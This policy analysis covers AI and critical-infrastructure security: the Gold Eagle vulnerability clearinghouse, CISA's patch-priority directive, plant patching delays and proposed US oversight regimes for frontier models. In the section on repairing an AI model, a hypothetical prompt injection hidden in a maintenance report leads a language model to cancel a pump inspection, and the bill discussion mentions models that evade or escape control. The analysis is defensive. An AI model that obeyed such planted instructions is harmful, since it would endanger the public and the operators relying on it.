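Security experts doubt that Gold Eagle is working on the right problem. Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards on disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, argues in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that finding flaws was never the main difficulty, and that most organisations lack a reliable process for handling the reports they already get. She adds that the clearinghouse can prevent duplicate scanning only among its participants, and that other researchers will keep scanning whatever they like.

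Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that the worry about validation is "probably a bit outdated" because AI tools now produce far fewer false reports. The 94% confirmation rate on Anthropic's dashboard supports his view, though the poor severity ratings suggest that people still need to review the findings. Lorenc sees more value in telling operators about a flaw and how to respond to it. The government knows which industries foreign hackers are targeting, and a small utility has no other way to find out.

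The choice of the Treasury also drew criticism. Large banks were among the first users of Mythos, which helps explain the choice, but maintainers and researchers have worked with CISA and CERT/CC for years and have no such relationship with the Treasury. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, would rather rebuild CISA, which has lost staff and partnerships. Moussouris thinks CERT/CC has too few analysts for a programme of this size, so reports could wait weeks or months.

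A single store of unpatched flaws would also be valuable to hackers, and government systems are vulnerable. Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026) describes one example, though it did not involve VINCE. Gold Eagle could reduce the risk by deleting technical details once the maintainer has them and keeping only what it needs to track the repair.

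Private organisations have started similar projects. The Linux Foundation's Akrites coordinates disclosure, Chainguard's Athena organises findings, and Lightwell, from IBM and Red Hat, sells fixes. Stamos sees these as evidence that the government isn't needed. But a company that sells fixes has little reason to help a town that can't pay, and none of the three has the government's intelligence about attackers. Gold Eagle would add most by concentrating on flaws that affect essential services and leaving the rest to existing channels.

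Gold Eagle's results are hard to judge. The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle was already receiving and ranking flaws, but gave no numbers. On August 14 CISA published a fact sheet on the software that processes the reports. There appear to be no public figures on how many flaws the clearinghouse has helped to fix, or how long the fixes took. Moussouris had urged the government to measure repair times before the programme started, since nobody could otherwise tell whether it made a difference. In November the White House was reorganising its cyber policy and operations after a change of leadership, which may slow the work further.

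### Which flaws to fix first

CISA can order repairs, but only within the civilian part of the federal government. On June 10 it issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which tells agencies to rank flaws by urgency instead of rushing to patch them all. CISA (2026) bases the ranking on whether outsiders can reach the device, whether attackers are known to be exploiting the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control the flaw gives them. The most urgent cases have a three-day deadline, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), another Wiley alert. The least urgent can wait until the agency next upgrades the system, according to Inside Privacy. Agencies must have the process running by December 7.

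The question about known attacks refers to the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, which CISA started in 2021. CISA adds a flaw only if it has a CVE number, there is evidence that it has been exploited, and there is clear advice on how to protect against it. *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the catalog had more than 1,600 entries by July.

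Ranking makes sense because attackers use few of the flaws that people find. VulnCheck confirmed attacks on 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3%, about the same share as for other flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. An operator that fixed those 14 first would remove most of the immediate danger. However, a flaw enters the catalog only after somebody has suffered an attack and noticed it. Attackers could also start using many more flaws once AI makes attacks easy to write.

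CISA encourages infrastructure operators to use the same method. Suppose 5 of the waterworks' 40 controllers are reachable from the internet and the rest are behind a firewall. The five need protection the same day, while the others can probably wait for a planned outage. The waterworks should also consider what each pump does, which the directive leaves out. The controller of a pump that supplies a hospital should be protected before that of a pump that fills an ornamental lake, even if a hacker would gain equal control of both.

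### Why plants wait longer

Organisations are slow to repair even the flaws that attackers already use. In 2025 they fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalog, down from 38% a year earlier, according to Verizon figures cited by the security company Tenable. These figures cover organisations in general, and plants are probably slower still.

A browser maker can repair many flaws at once, as Mozilla did when it shipped 271 fixes in a single Firefox release, according to Eclypsium's *Mythos Finds Vulnerabilities. But Can Anyone Patch Fast Enough?*. The maker of the pump controller has to put the corrected library into its own software and test the result on every model it sells. The waterworks then tests the update on a spare controller, if it has one, and waits until it can stop the pumps to install the update.

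Suppose the two rounds of testing take two months in total and the waterworks has one planned outage a year. If the corrected library is equally likely to arrive at any time of year, the wait after testing ranges from nothing to 12 months and averages six, which makes the average total delay eight months. AI that wrote the library patch in a day instead of two weeks would save 13 days before testing starts. A second planned outage each year, six months from the first, would shorten the average wait by three months.

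Better coordination therefore does little for plants unless they also get more staff, spare equipment or chances to stop work. Jacob Krell of the consultancy Suzu Labs told Muncaster much the same thing about Gold Eagle.

In the meantime, the waterworks needs compensating measures. It could set its firewall so that only the control-room computer can send messages to the controllers. An attacker would then have to take over that computer before trying to exploit the flaw. If the waterworks doesn't use the data exchange that open62541 provides, it can turn that function off. It could also disconnect the controllers from the network completely, but staff would then have to visit the pumps to take readings.

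These measures don't remove the flaw. A contractor's infected laptop, plugged in behind the firewall, could still reach the controllers. A badly written firewall rule can also block a command that the pumps need, so engineers should test the rule before relying on it. Protection tends to weaken over time, for example when someone opens a connection for a repair and forgets to close it. The waterworks should make one person responsible for each measure and check it regularly until the patch is installed.

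### Repairing an AI model

CISA's disclosure process also covers AI. If the flaw is in the ordinary software around a model, such as the program that checks passwords, engineers can patch it in the usual way. A flaw in what the model has learned is harder to fix, because engineers usually can't correct it by changing a few numbers in the network without affecting anything else.

In a hypothetical case, the waterworks uses a language model to read maintenance reports and schedule inspections. A researcher hides an instruction in a report, and in 20 of 100 attempts the model follows it and cancels a pump inspection. The waterworks and its supplier have four main ways to respond.

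| Repair | What it does | What can go wrong | What to test again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower permissions | Lets the model propose a cancellation but not make one | Staff may approve bad proposals without reading them | Whether the model can reach the function another way, and whether staff catch errors |
| Filter | Blocks reports that seem to contain hidden instructions | Attackers reword the instruction, or the filter blocks genuine reports | New versions of the attack and a large sample of normal reports |
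| Rollback | Brings back an earlier version of the model | The old version may have the same flaw or others | The attack, and everything that later versions had fixed |
| Retraining | Teaches the model to ignore such instructions | The model gets worse at another task | The attack and the model's whole job |

Narrower permissions should usually come first, because the waterworks can impose them in minutes and they work even if the model is still easy to fool. A filter is also quick to add, but it can block harmless requests, as Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 did.

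Rolling back the software was enough for most of the affected Airbus A320s, but rollback helps with an AI model only if a recent update introduced the flaw and the supplier still offers the previous version. Retraining takes the longest and may be the only repair that makes the model itself less likely to obey.

A repair to a language model is harder to test than a software patch. A programmer who corrects the size check in open62541 can show exactly why the bad data no longer passes, but nobody can do the same for a retrained language model, so testers have to rely on repeated attacks. If 300 varied attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1% under the 3/*n* rule. An attacker who sent 500 similar reports could expect up to five to work, and real attackers will also try wordings the testers didn't think of.

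Who installs the repair depends on where the model runs. A developer can update a hosted model for all customers at once, so the waterworks, like a grid operator, should require notice of updates in its contract. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but each operator has to install it and keeps using the flawed version until it does.

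## Which bodies could run each stage

The arrangements for controlling AI in and around essential services differ widely in who tests, who decides and who must act on the result.

| Case | Who tests | Who decides | Who may restrict or withdraw | Who must repair | Is the power binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices (US) | The maker | FDA | FDA | The maker; hospitals install the fix | Yes |
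| Driverless cars (California) | The company | DMV, plus CPUC for fares | DMV and CPUC; NHTSA can order a recall | The company | Yes |
| Airliners | The maker | FAA or EASA | FAA or EASA | The maker designs the fix; airlines must apply it | Yes |
| Power grids and nuclear plants (US) | The operator | The operator; the NRC for riskier nuclear changes | NERC and FERC can fine; the NRC can shut a plant | The operator | Yes, but few rules mention AI |
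| Infrastructure AI under the EU AI Act | The supplier | The supplier | The national authority | The supplier | Yes, from December 2027 |
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic and its partners | Anthropic | Anthropic | Nobody | Only through Anthropic's terms |
| US review of frontier models | The NSA and other agencies | The NSA on coverage, the developer on release | The Commerce Department, through export controls | Nobody | No, but export controls are |
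| UK tests of frontier models | AISI | The developer | The developer | Nobody | No |
| Gold Eagle | Participants find flaws and analysts confirm them | The software's maintainer | Nobody | Nobody | No |

For medical devices, cars and airliners, companies run most of the tests and a public body decides whether the results are good enough. For frontier models, AISI and the NSA run tests themselves, but neither can stop a release.

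There are five main designs for dividing the work differently.

| Design | Expertise | Independence | Legal power | Speed | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector regulators with a shared laboratory | Strong on the service; the laboratory adds AI skills | Good, if the laboratory has a right of access | Strong in some sectors, absent in others | Slow to write rules, quick to issue orders | Can stop an operator using one, but not an attacker |
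| A single licensing agency | Would take years to build | Good at first | Strong, but needs a new law | Slow | Could block publication at home, but not abroad |
| Security agencies | Strong on hacking, weak on plants | Good towards developers; few outside checks | Voluntary review, plus export controls | Up to 30 days | The US framework leaves them out |
| Licensed private assessors | Can hire quickly | Depends on who licenses and pays them | Needs a public body behind it | Can work during development | Can check a model before release |
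| Self-assessment under liability | Best knowledge of the product | None | Courts, after the harm | Fastest | Often nobody to sue |

### Sector regulators with a shared laboratory

Sector regulators know their industries but usually have few AI specialists. A central laboratory could test models for all of them, so that the FDA, the FAA and NERC wouldn't each have to recruit from the same small pool of people. For example, the laboratory could measure how often a model obeys instructions hidden in a document, and the regulator could work out what that would mean in a hospital or a control room.

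CAISI, the testing centre in the Commerce Department, is the obvious candidate in the United States. On June 25, 2026, the House science committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's text (House Science Committee, 2026) would give the Commerce Department 60 days to set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST. OpenAI has proposed making CAISI the government's leading evaluator of frontier models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI would benefit from another part of its proposal, which would replace state AI laws with one federal law.

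To support sector regulators, CAISI would need a legal right of access to models, which its voluntary agreements don't give it, and a duty to share its findings with them. Other countries could also use the results. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for controlling deployment or for reporting incidents. They want countries to coordinate their tests so the results are comparable.

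This design suits AI used within a service better than the other designs do, because the regulator can judge the whole system and already has power over the operator. It works badly where the regulator is weak, as with US water utilities, which have no cybersecurity regulator comparable to NERC. It also does little to stop an outsider from using a model to attack a plant, since no sector regulator has power over the attacker or the model's developer.

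### A single agency on the FDA model

*Safe before sale* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued that developers of foundation models should have to prove their models are safe and get a regulator's approval at set points, as the FDA requires for the riskiest medical products. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), from the AI Now Institute, an American research group, drew on a discussion among experts. It concluded that a regulator has the most power before a product goes on sale, because the company still needs its permission, and that review makes companies find out whether their products work. The second effect would help utilities, which often have little to go on except a supplier's claims.

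Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how such a system could grow out of existing duties. At first, companies would only share the results of their own safety tests. Later, independent testers such as AISI would also run tests, and eventually a regulator would decide whether a high-risk model could be deployed. If the tests did not show that the model was acceptably safe, the regulator could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Governments could enforce this "release gate" by denying advanced chips to companies that refused to take part.

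Belfield proposes selecting models for examination by the computing power used to train them, because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. This would keep the regulator's job manageable, since he expects only five to ten companies to matter. But he concedes that his case would be much weaker if better algorithms or distributed training let developers build strong models with less concentrated computing power.

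An agency would also struggle to keep up with new versions. Anthropic released three versions of Mythos 5 between June and November 2026. If an agency had taken 90 days to review each one, the FDA's usual target for a 510(k), it would still have been reviewing the September version when the November one was ready. The agency could approve some updates in advance, as the FDA does with change control plans, but a developer can't easily predict what a more capable model will be able to do.

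The FDA also judges a product mainly by its intended use, and a general-purpose model has no single use. A release gate therefore makes sense for hacking ability, which is a property of the model and can harm people anywhere. It makes much less sense for the quality of the model's advice in a particular control room, which depends on that room's data, staff and equipment.

Creating a new agency would also take political effort, and an earlier attempt failed. In its 2023–24 term, the U.S. Congress did not pass a Senate bill that would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power.

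### Security agencies and federal research centres

The NSA knows how foreign hackers work and can use classified information in its tests. But under the June 2026 executive order, it both writes the benchmark and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no qualified outsider could catch a mistake.

The Federation's plan would have the Defense Department choose federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These laboratories, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work for the government under long-term contracts. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

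The centres would be more independent of developers than a private auditor is, but less independent of the government, because the Defense Department would choose them and the NSA is part of that department. Given its legal fight with the department, Anthropic could reasonably doubt that an assessor the department had picked was neutral. It would be better for NIST to choose the centres.

Outside assessment also takes time. The review lasts at most 30 days, so the centres would have to test alongside the NSA instead of checking its work afterwards.

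The other half of the plan is easier to adopt. NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, would publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, based on what an organisation does. For example, a company might qualify if it makes controllers for power or water plants and can keep the model's logs secure. Suppliers left out of Project Glasswing could then see what they needed to change. The government should publish the criteria even if it rejects the outside assessors.

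### Licensed private assessors and the bills in Congress

Private assessors can usually hire specialists faster and pay them more than a government agency can. The FRONTIER Act, the main bill in Congress on frontier models, relies on private assessors. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026 with four colleagues from both parties (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). In September the bill was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

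The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a system in which the Commerce Department would license "independent verification organizations". A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the past three years would have to retain one. The verifier would continuously check whether the developer was keeping catastrophic risk acceptably low, and could see unredacted records at any time. Catastrophic risk means a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident of certain kinds.

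A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Department. The department could then suspend the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, or 90 days on a full one, and could renew the suspension only with new evidence. It would have to tell the developer the reasons for each order and what the developer must do to get it lifted, neither of which it told Anthropic when it banned the company's models in June.

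Fathom, which campaigns for this approach, argues that AI changes too fast for fixed rules and wants a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation praises the bill for keeping detailed technical standards out of the law. Verifiers could improve their tests as models changed, without waiting for Congress.

A developer would choose its own verifier, which creates the same conflict of interest as the Joint Commitment's audits. The bill addresses this mainly through licensing. Under the House of Representatives text, a verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry. It would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had found the problem and the developer had not acted on its advice.

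That rule is good, but disasters are too rare to expose many bad verifiers. A careless verifier that overlooks a 2% annual chance of catastrophe still has about an 82% chance of going ten years without one (0.98^10). The Commerce Department would therefore have to inspect verifiers' work as they do it, for example by having CAISI repeat some of their tests. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the office in charge will be underpowered.

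Under the bill, a verifier would also ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with large enough commercial benefits could therefore pass despite a serious danger to a power grid, and the people who benefited most might not be the ones who lost electricity.

The bill covers open-weight models. It lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", which requires the developer to publish a new report on the model's risks. An emergency order could stop a planned release but not undo a completed one. The bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. They would have to take improvements in efficiency into account, even though such improvements are a reason to lower the threshold.

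In October Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The two bills use the same figures for deaths and damage and the same 72-hour deadline, but differ in who holds power.

| Question | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may assess a developer? | Organisations that the Commerce Department licenses | Evaluators who register and certify themselves |
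| Who sets standards for assessors? | The Commerce Department | Nobody |
| Who can block a model? | The Commerce Department | A federal court, at the department's request |
| What happens to state law? | Overrides state rules on frontier-model transparency, audits and incident reports | Does much the same, and also stops states suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that developers could pay their evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects that, without standards, evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". Hashim also reports that a court would have to weigh the harm an order would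 do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model in use.

Anthropic has an understandable reason to want a court involved, since a judge would have asked the government for evidence before the June ban. But the draft goes much further than that experience justifies. It also goes further than Anthropic's June proposal, which Quartz (2026) described as giving the government authority to block or delay dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act protects developers without requiring a court case before every suspension, because a developer can demand a quick hearing at which the government must justify its order.

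The draft is better than the FRONTIER Act in a few respects. Hashim says it has good provisions on developers' security and includes ways to deal with models that escape containment. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the wording on state law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

State law is a point of dispute for both bills. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) described the Great American AI Act, an earlier and broader draft, as the best federal framework so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. The FRONTIER Act is narrower and leaves states free to regulate how people use and deploy AI. This freedom matters for infrastructure because state commissions oversee local power networks.

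Neither bill would help soon. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act on January 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due at the end of June, and the largest developers would have until January 2028 to hire someone for their first compliance audit.

### Self-assessment under liability

A developer or operator could instead judge its own system and pay for any harm the system caused. The company knows the product best, and it has a reason to prevent accidents if it expects to pay for them. The law professor Gabriel Weil argued in 2024 that developers should pay even when nobody can prove carelessness, and should pay extra when an accident shows that a much worse one was possible.

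Liability works poorly for very large accidents. If a supplier worth $50 million causes a blackout that costs $2 billion, it can pay at most 2.5% of the damage. In many states the utility may not have to pay much either, because its regulator-approved terms of service often protect it from outage claims unless it was grossly negligent. The developer of an open-weight model may also be hard to hold liable, because it may be in another country and users may have changed the model since its release.

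Insurers could fill part of the gap, because they have money to pay claims and a reason to check a system before covering it. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a machine-readable certificate for insurers, regulators and operators. Each certificate would cover one use of a model in one place and list the permitted scope, the conditions and an expiry date. An authority could revoke it after an accident or if the model's performance drifted.

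The system would have to meet a threshold score, on a scale from 0 to 100, for each of five measures: risk, alignment with its intended purpose, effects on third parties, human control, and quality of records. For critical infrastructure, the lower end of each score's margin of error would have to meet the threshold. A human control score of 83, plus or minus 5, would fail a threshold of 80 because its lower end is 78.

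Certifying the use instead of the model is the right idea for infrastructure, and a certificate that named the exact model version would expose a supplier's unannounced update. The scores are less convincing. Saparning defines the risk score as the expected harm, yet a system needs a high score to pass, so that scale would have to be reversed. It is also unclear how anyone would turn a control-room tool's "alignment" into a number. The certificate's cryptography can prove that nobody altered the evidence, but it can't establish the quality of that evidence.

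An operator also has to judge whether it is ready to use a particular AI system. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) offers institutions a test for this. The test covers approvals and working practices, data, human oversight, funding after the pilot, and legal questions. The outcome can be no use, a limited pilot or wider use.

The researchers based the test on two AI projects in a large public school system. In one project, the team took two months to build an early model that estimates children's body measurements from photographs, then needed more than six more months to arrange data collection at other schools. Two projects cannot show that institutions that pass the test do better, and the researchers do not present it as a validated score. It is still useful because it covers questions that can't be answered by testing the model, such as who will pay to retrain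 the system in its third year.

The US Department of Homeland Security tried to divide these duties in a voluntary framework of November 2024, which lists separate responsibilities for cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and public bodies. The framework now has little official backing. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the department's AI safety board in January 2025, and the department dismissed its advisory committees the same month. Operators can still use the lists as a guide when they write contracts.

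US states have also stayed close to self-regulation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills on frontier AI had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law.

### A utility that wants switching advice

Suppose a regional utility wants a frontier model to recommend which switches staff should open or close to send power around a damaged line or isolate a line for repair. A bad recommendation could overload another line or, worse, put power back on a line that someone is touching. Staff would decide whether to follow each recommendation.

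| Stage | Owner | Evidence | Stop if | Power that no public body has or uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | The utility's engineers; CAISI for the model's hacking ability | Past faults and simulated ones, some with false sensor readings | Any advice would energise a line under repair, or results are worse than with the present method | Requiring these tests before use |
| Restricted access | The utility for what the model can reach; the developer for who may use it | A one-way data link, complete logs, and a drill without the model | The model gains a route to the switches, or logging fails | Making the developer keep the service running |
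| Staged release | The head of the control room | Shadow-mode results, then drills with planted errors | Staff accept any of 60 planted errors, or the developer changes the model | Approving each step |
| Vulnerability remediation | The supplier for software, the developer for the model, the utility for protection in the meantime | A reproduced flaw and a full retest after the repair | The flaw could change the advice and no compensating measure works | Ordering the developer to fix the model |

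The utility should start with the readiness test. If one person runs the control room at night and has no time to check the model's advice, the utility isn't ready to use it at night, however well the model scores.

Testing alone cannot make the tool safe enough. By the 3/*n* rule, a model that made no dangerous recommendations in 300 varied test cases could still make about 30 a year if it made 3,000 recommendations in total. A conventional program that checks each recommendation against the list of lines under repair and calculates the resulting power flows might catch 99% of them, leaving staff to catch about one every three years. Getting the same improvement from testing would take 30,000 cases without a dangerous recommendation. The utility should therefore require the conventional check whatever the test results.

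The number of planted errors, 60, comes from the same rule. If staff reject all of them, they probably accept fewer than 5% of errors like those in the drill. They are likely to do worse at the end of a long night during a real storm, so some drills should be run under pressure.

No public body has to approve the tool before the utility uses it. The state utility commission is better placed than NERC to act early. Where the commission controls what the utility may charge customers, it could refuse to let the utility recover the tool's cost unless the utility provides evidence from replay, simulation and shadow mode. The FRONTIER Act would leave that power with the states, but it would not close the gap itself, because its definition of catastrophic risk covers weapons, unsupervised attacks and crimes, and models that evade control. Bad advice that involved no deception would not count, even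 if it caused a city-wide blackout that killed more than 50 people.

Access is harder to secure. The developer can withdraw the model, and the Commerce Department can force it to do so overnight. A contract can require the developer to give notice of changes but cannot bind the government. An open-weight model on the utility's own computers would avoid this problem, since nobody could switch it off remotely. But the utility would have to install every fix itself and might have nobody to call when the model went wrong.

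Whether the developer repairs the model also depends on the contract. CISA and Gold Eagle can pass on a warning about the model, but neither can make the developer retrain it. A regional utility is a small customer for a frontier developer and may not get good terms by itself. Several utilities could negotiate together for a repair deadline, access to the previous version and a retest they can watch. If the flaw could affect the tool's advice, the utility should disconnect the tool and have its staff plan the switching until a repair passes that retest.
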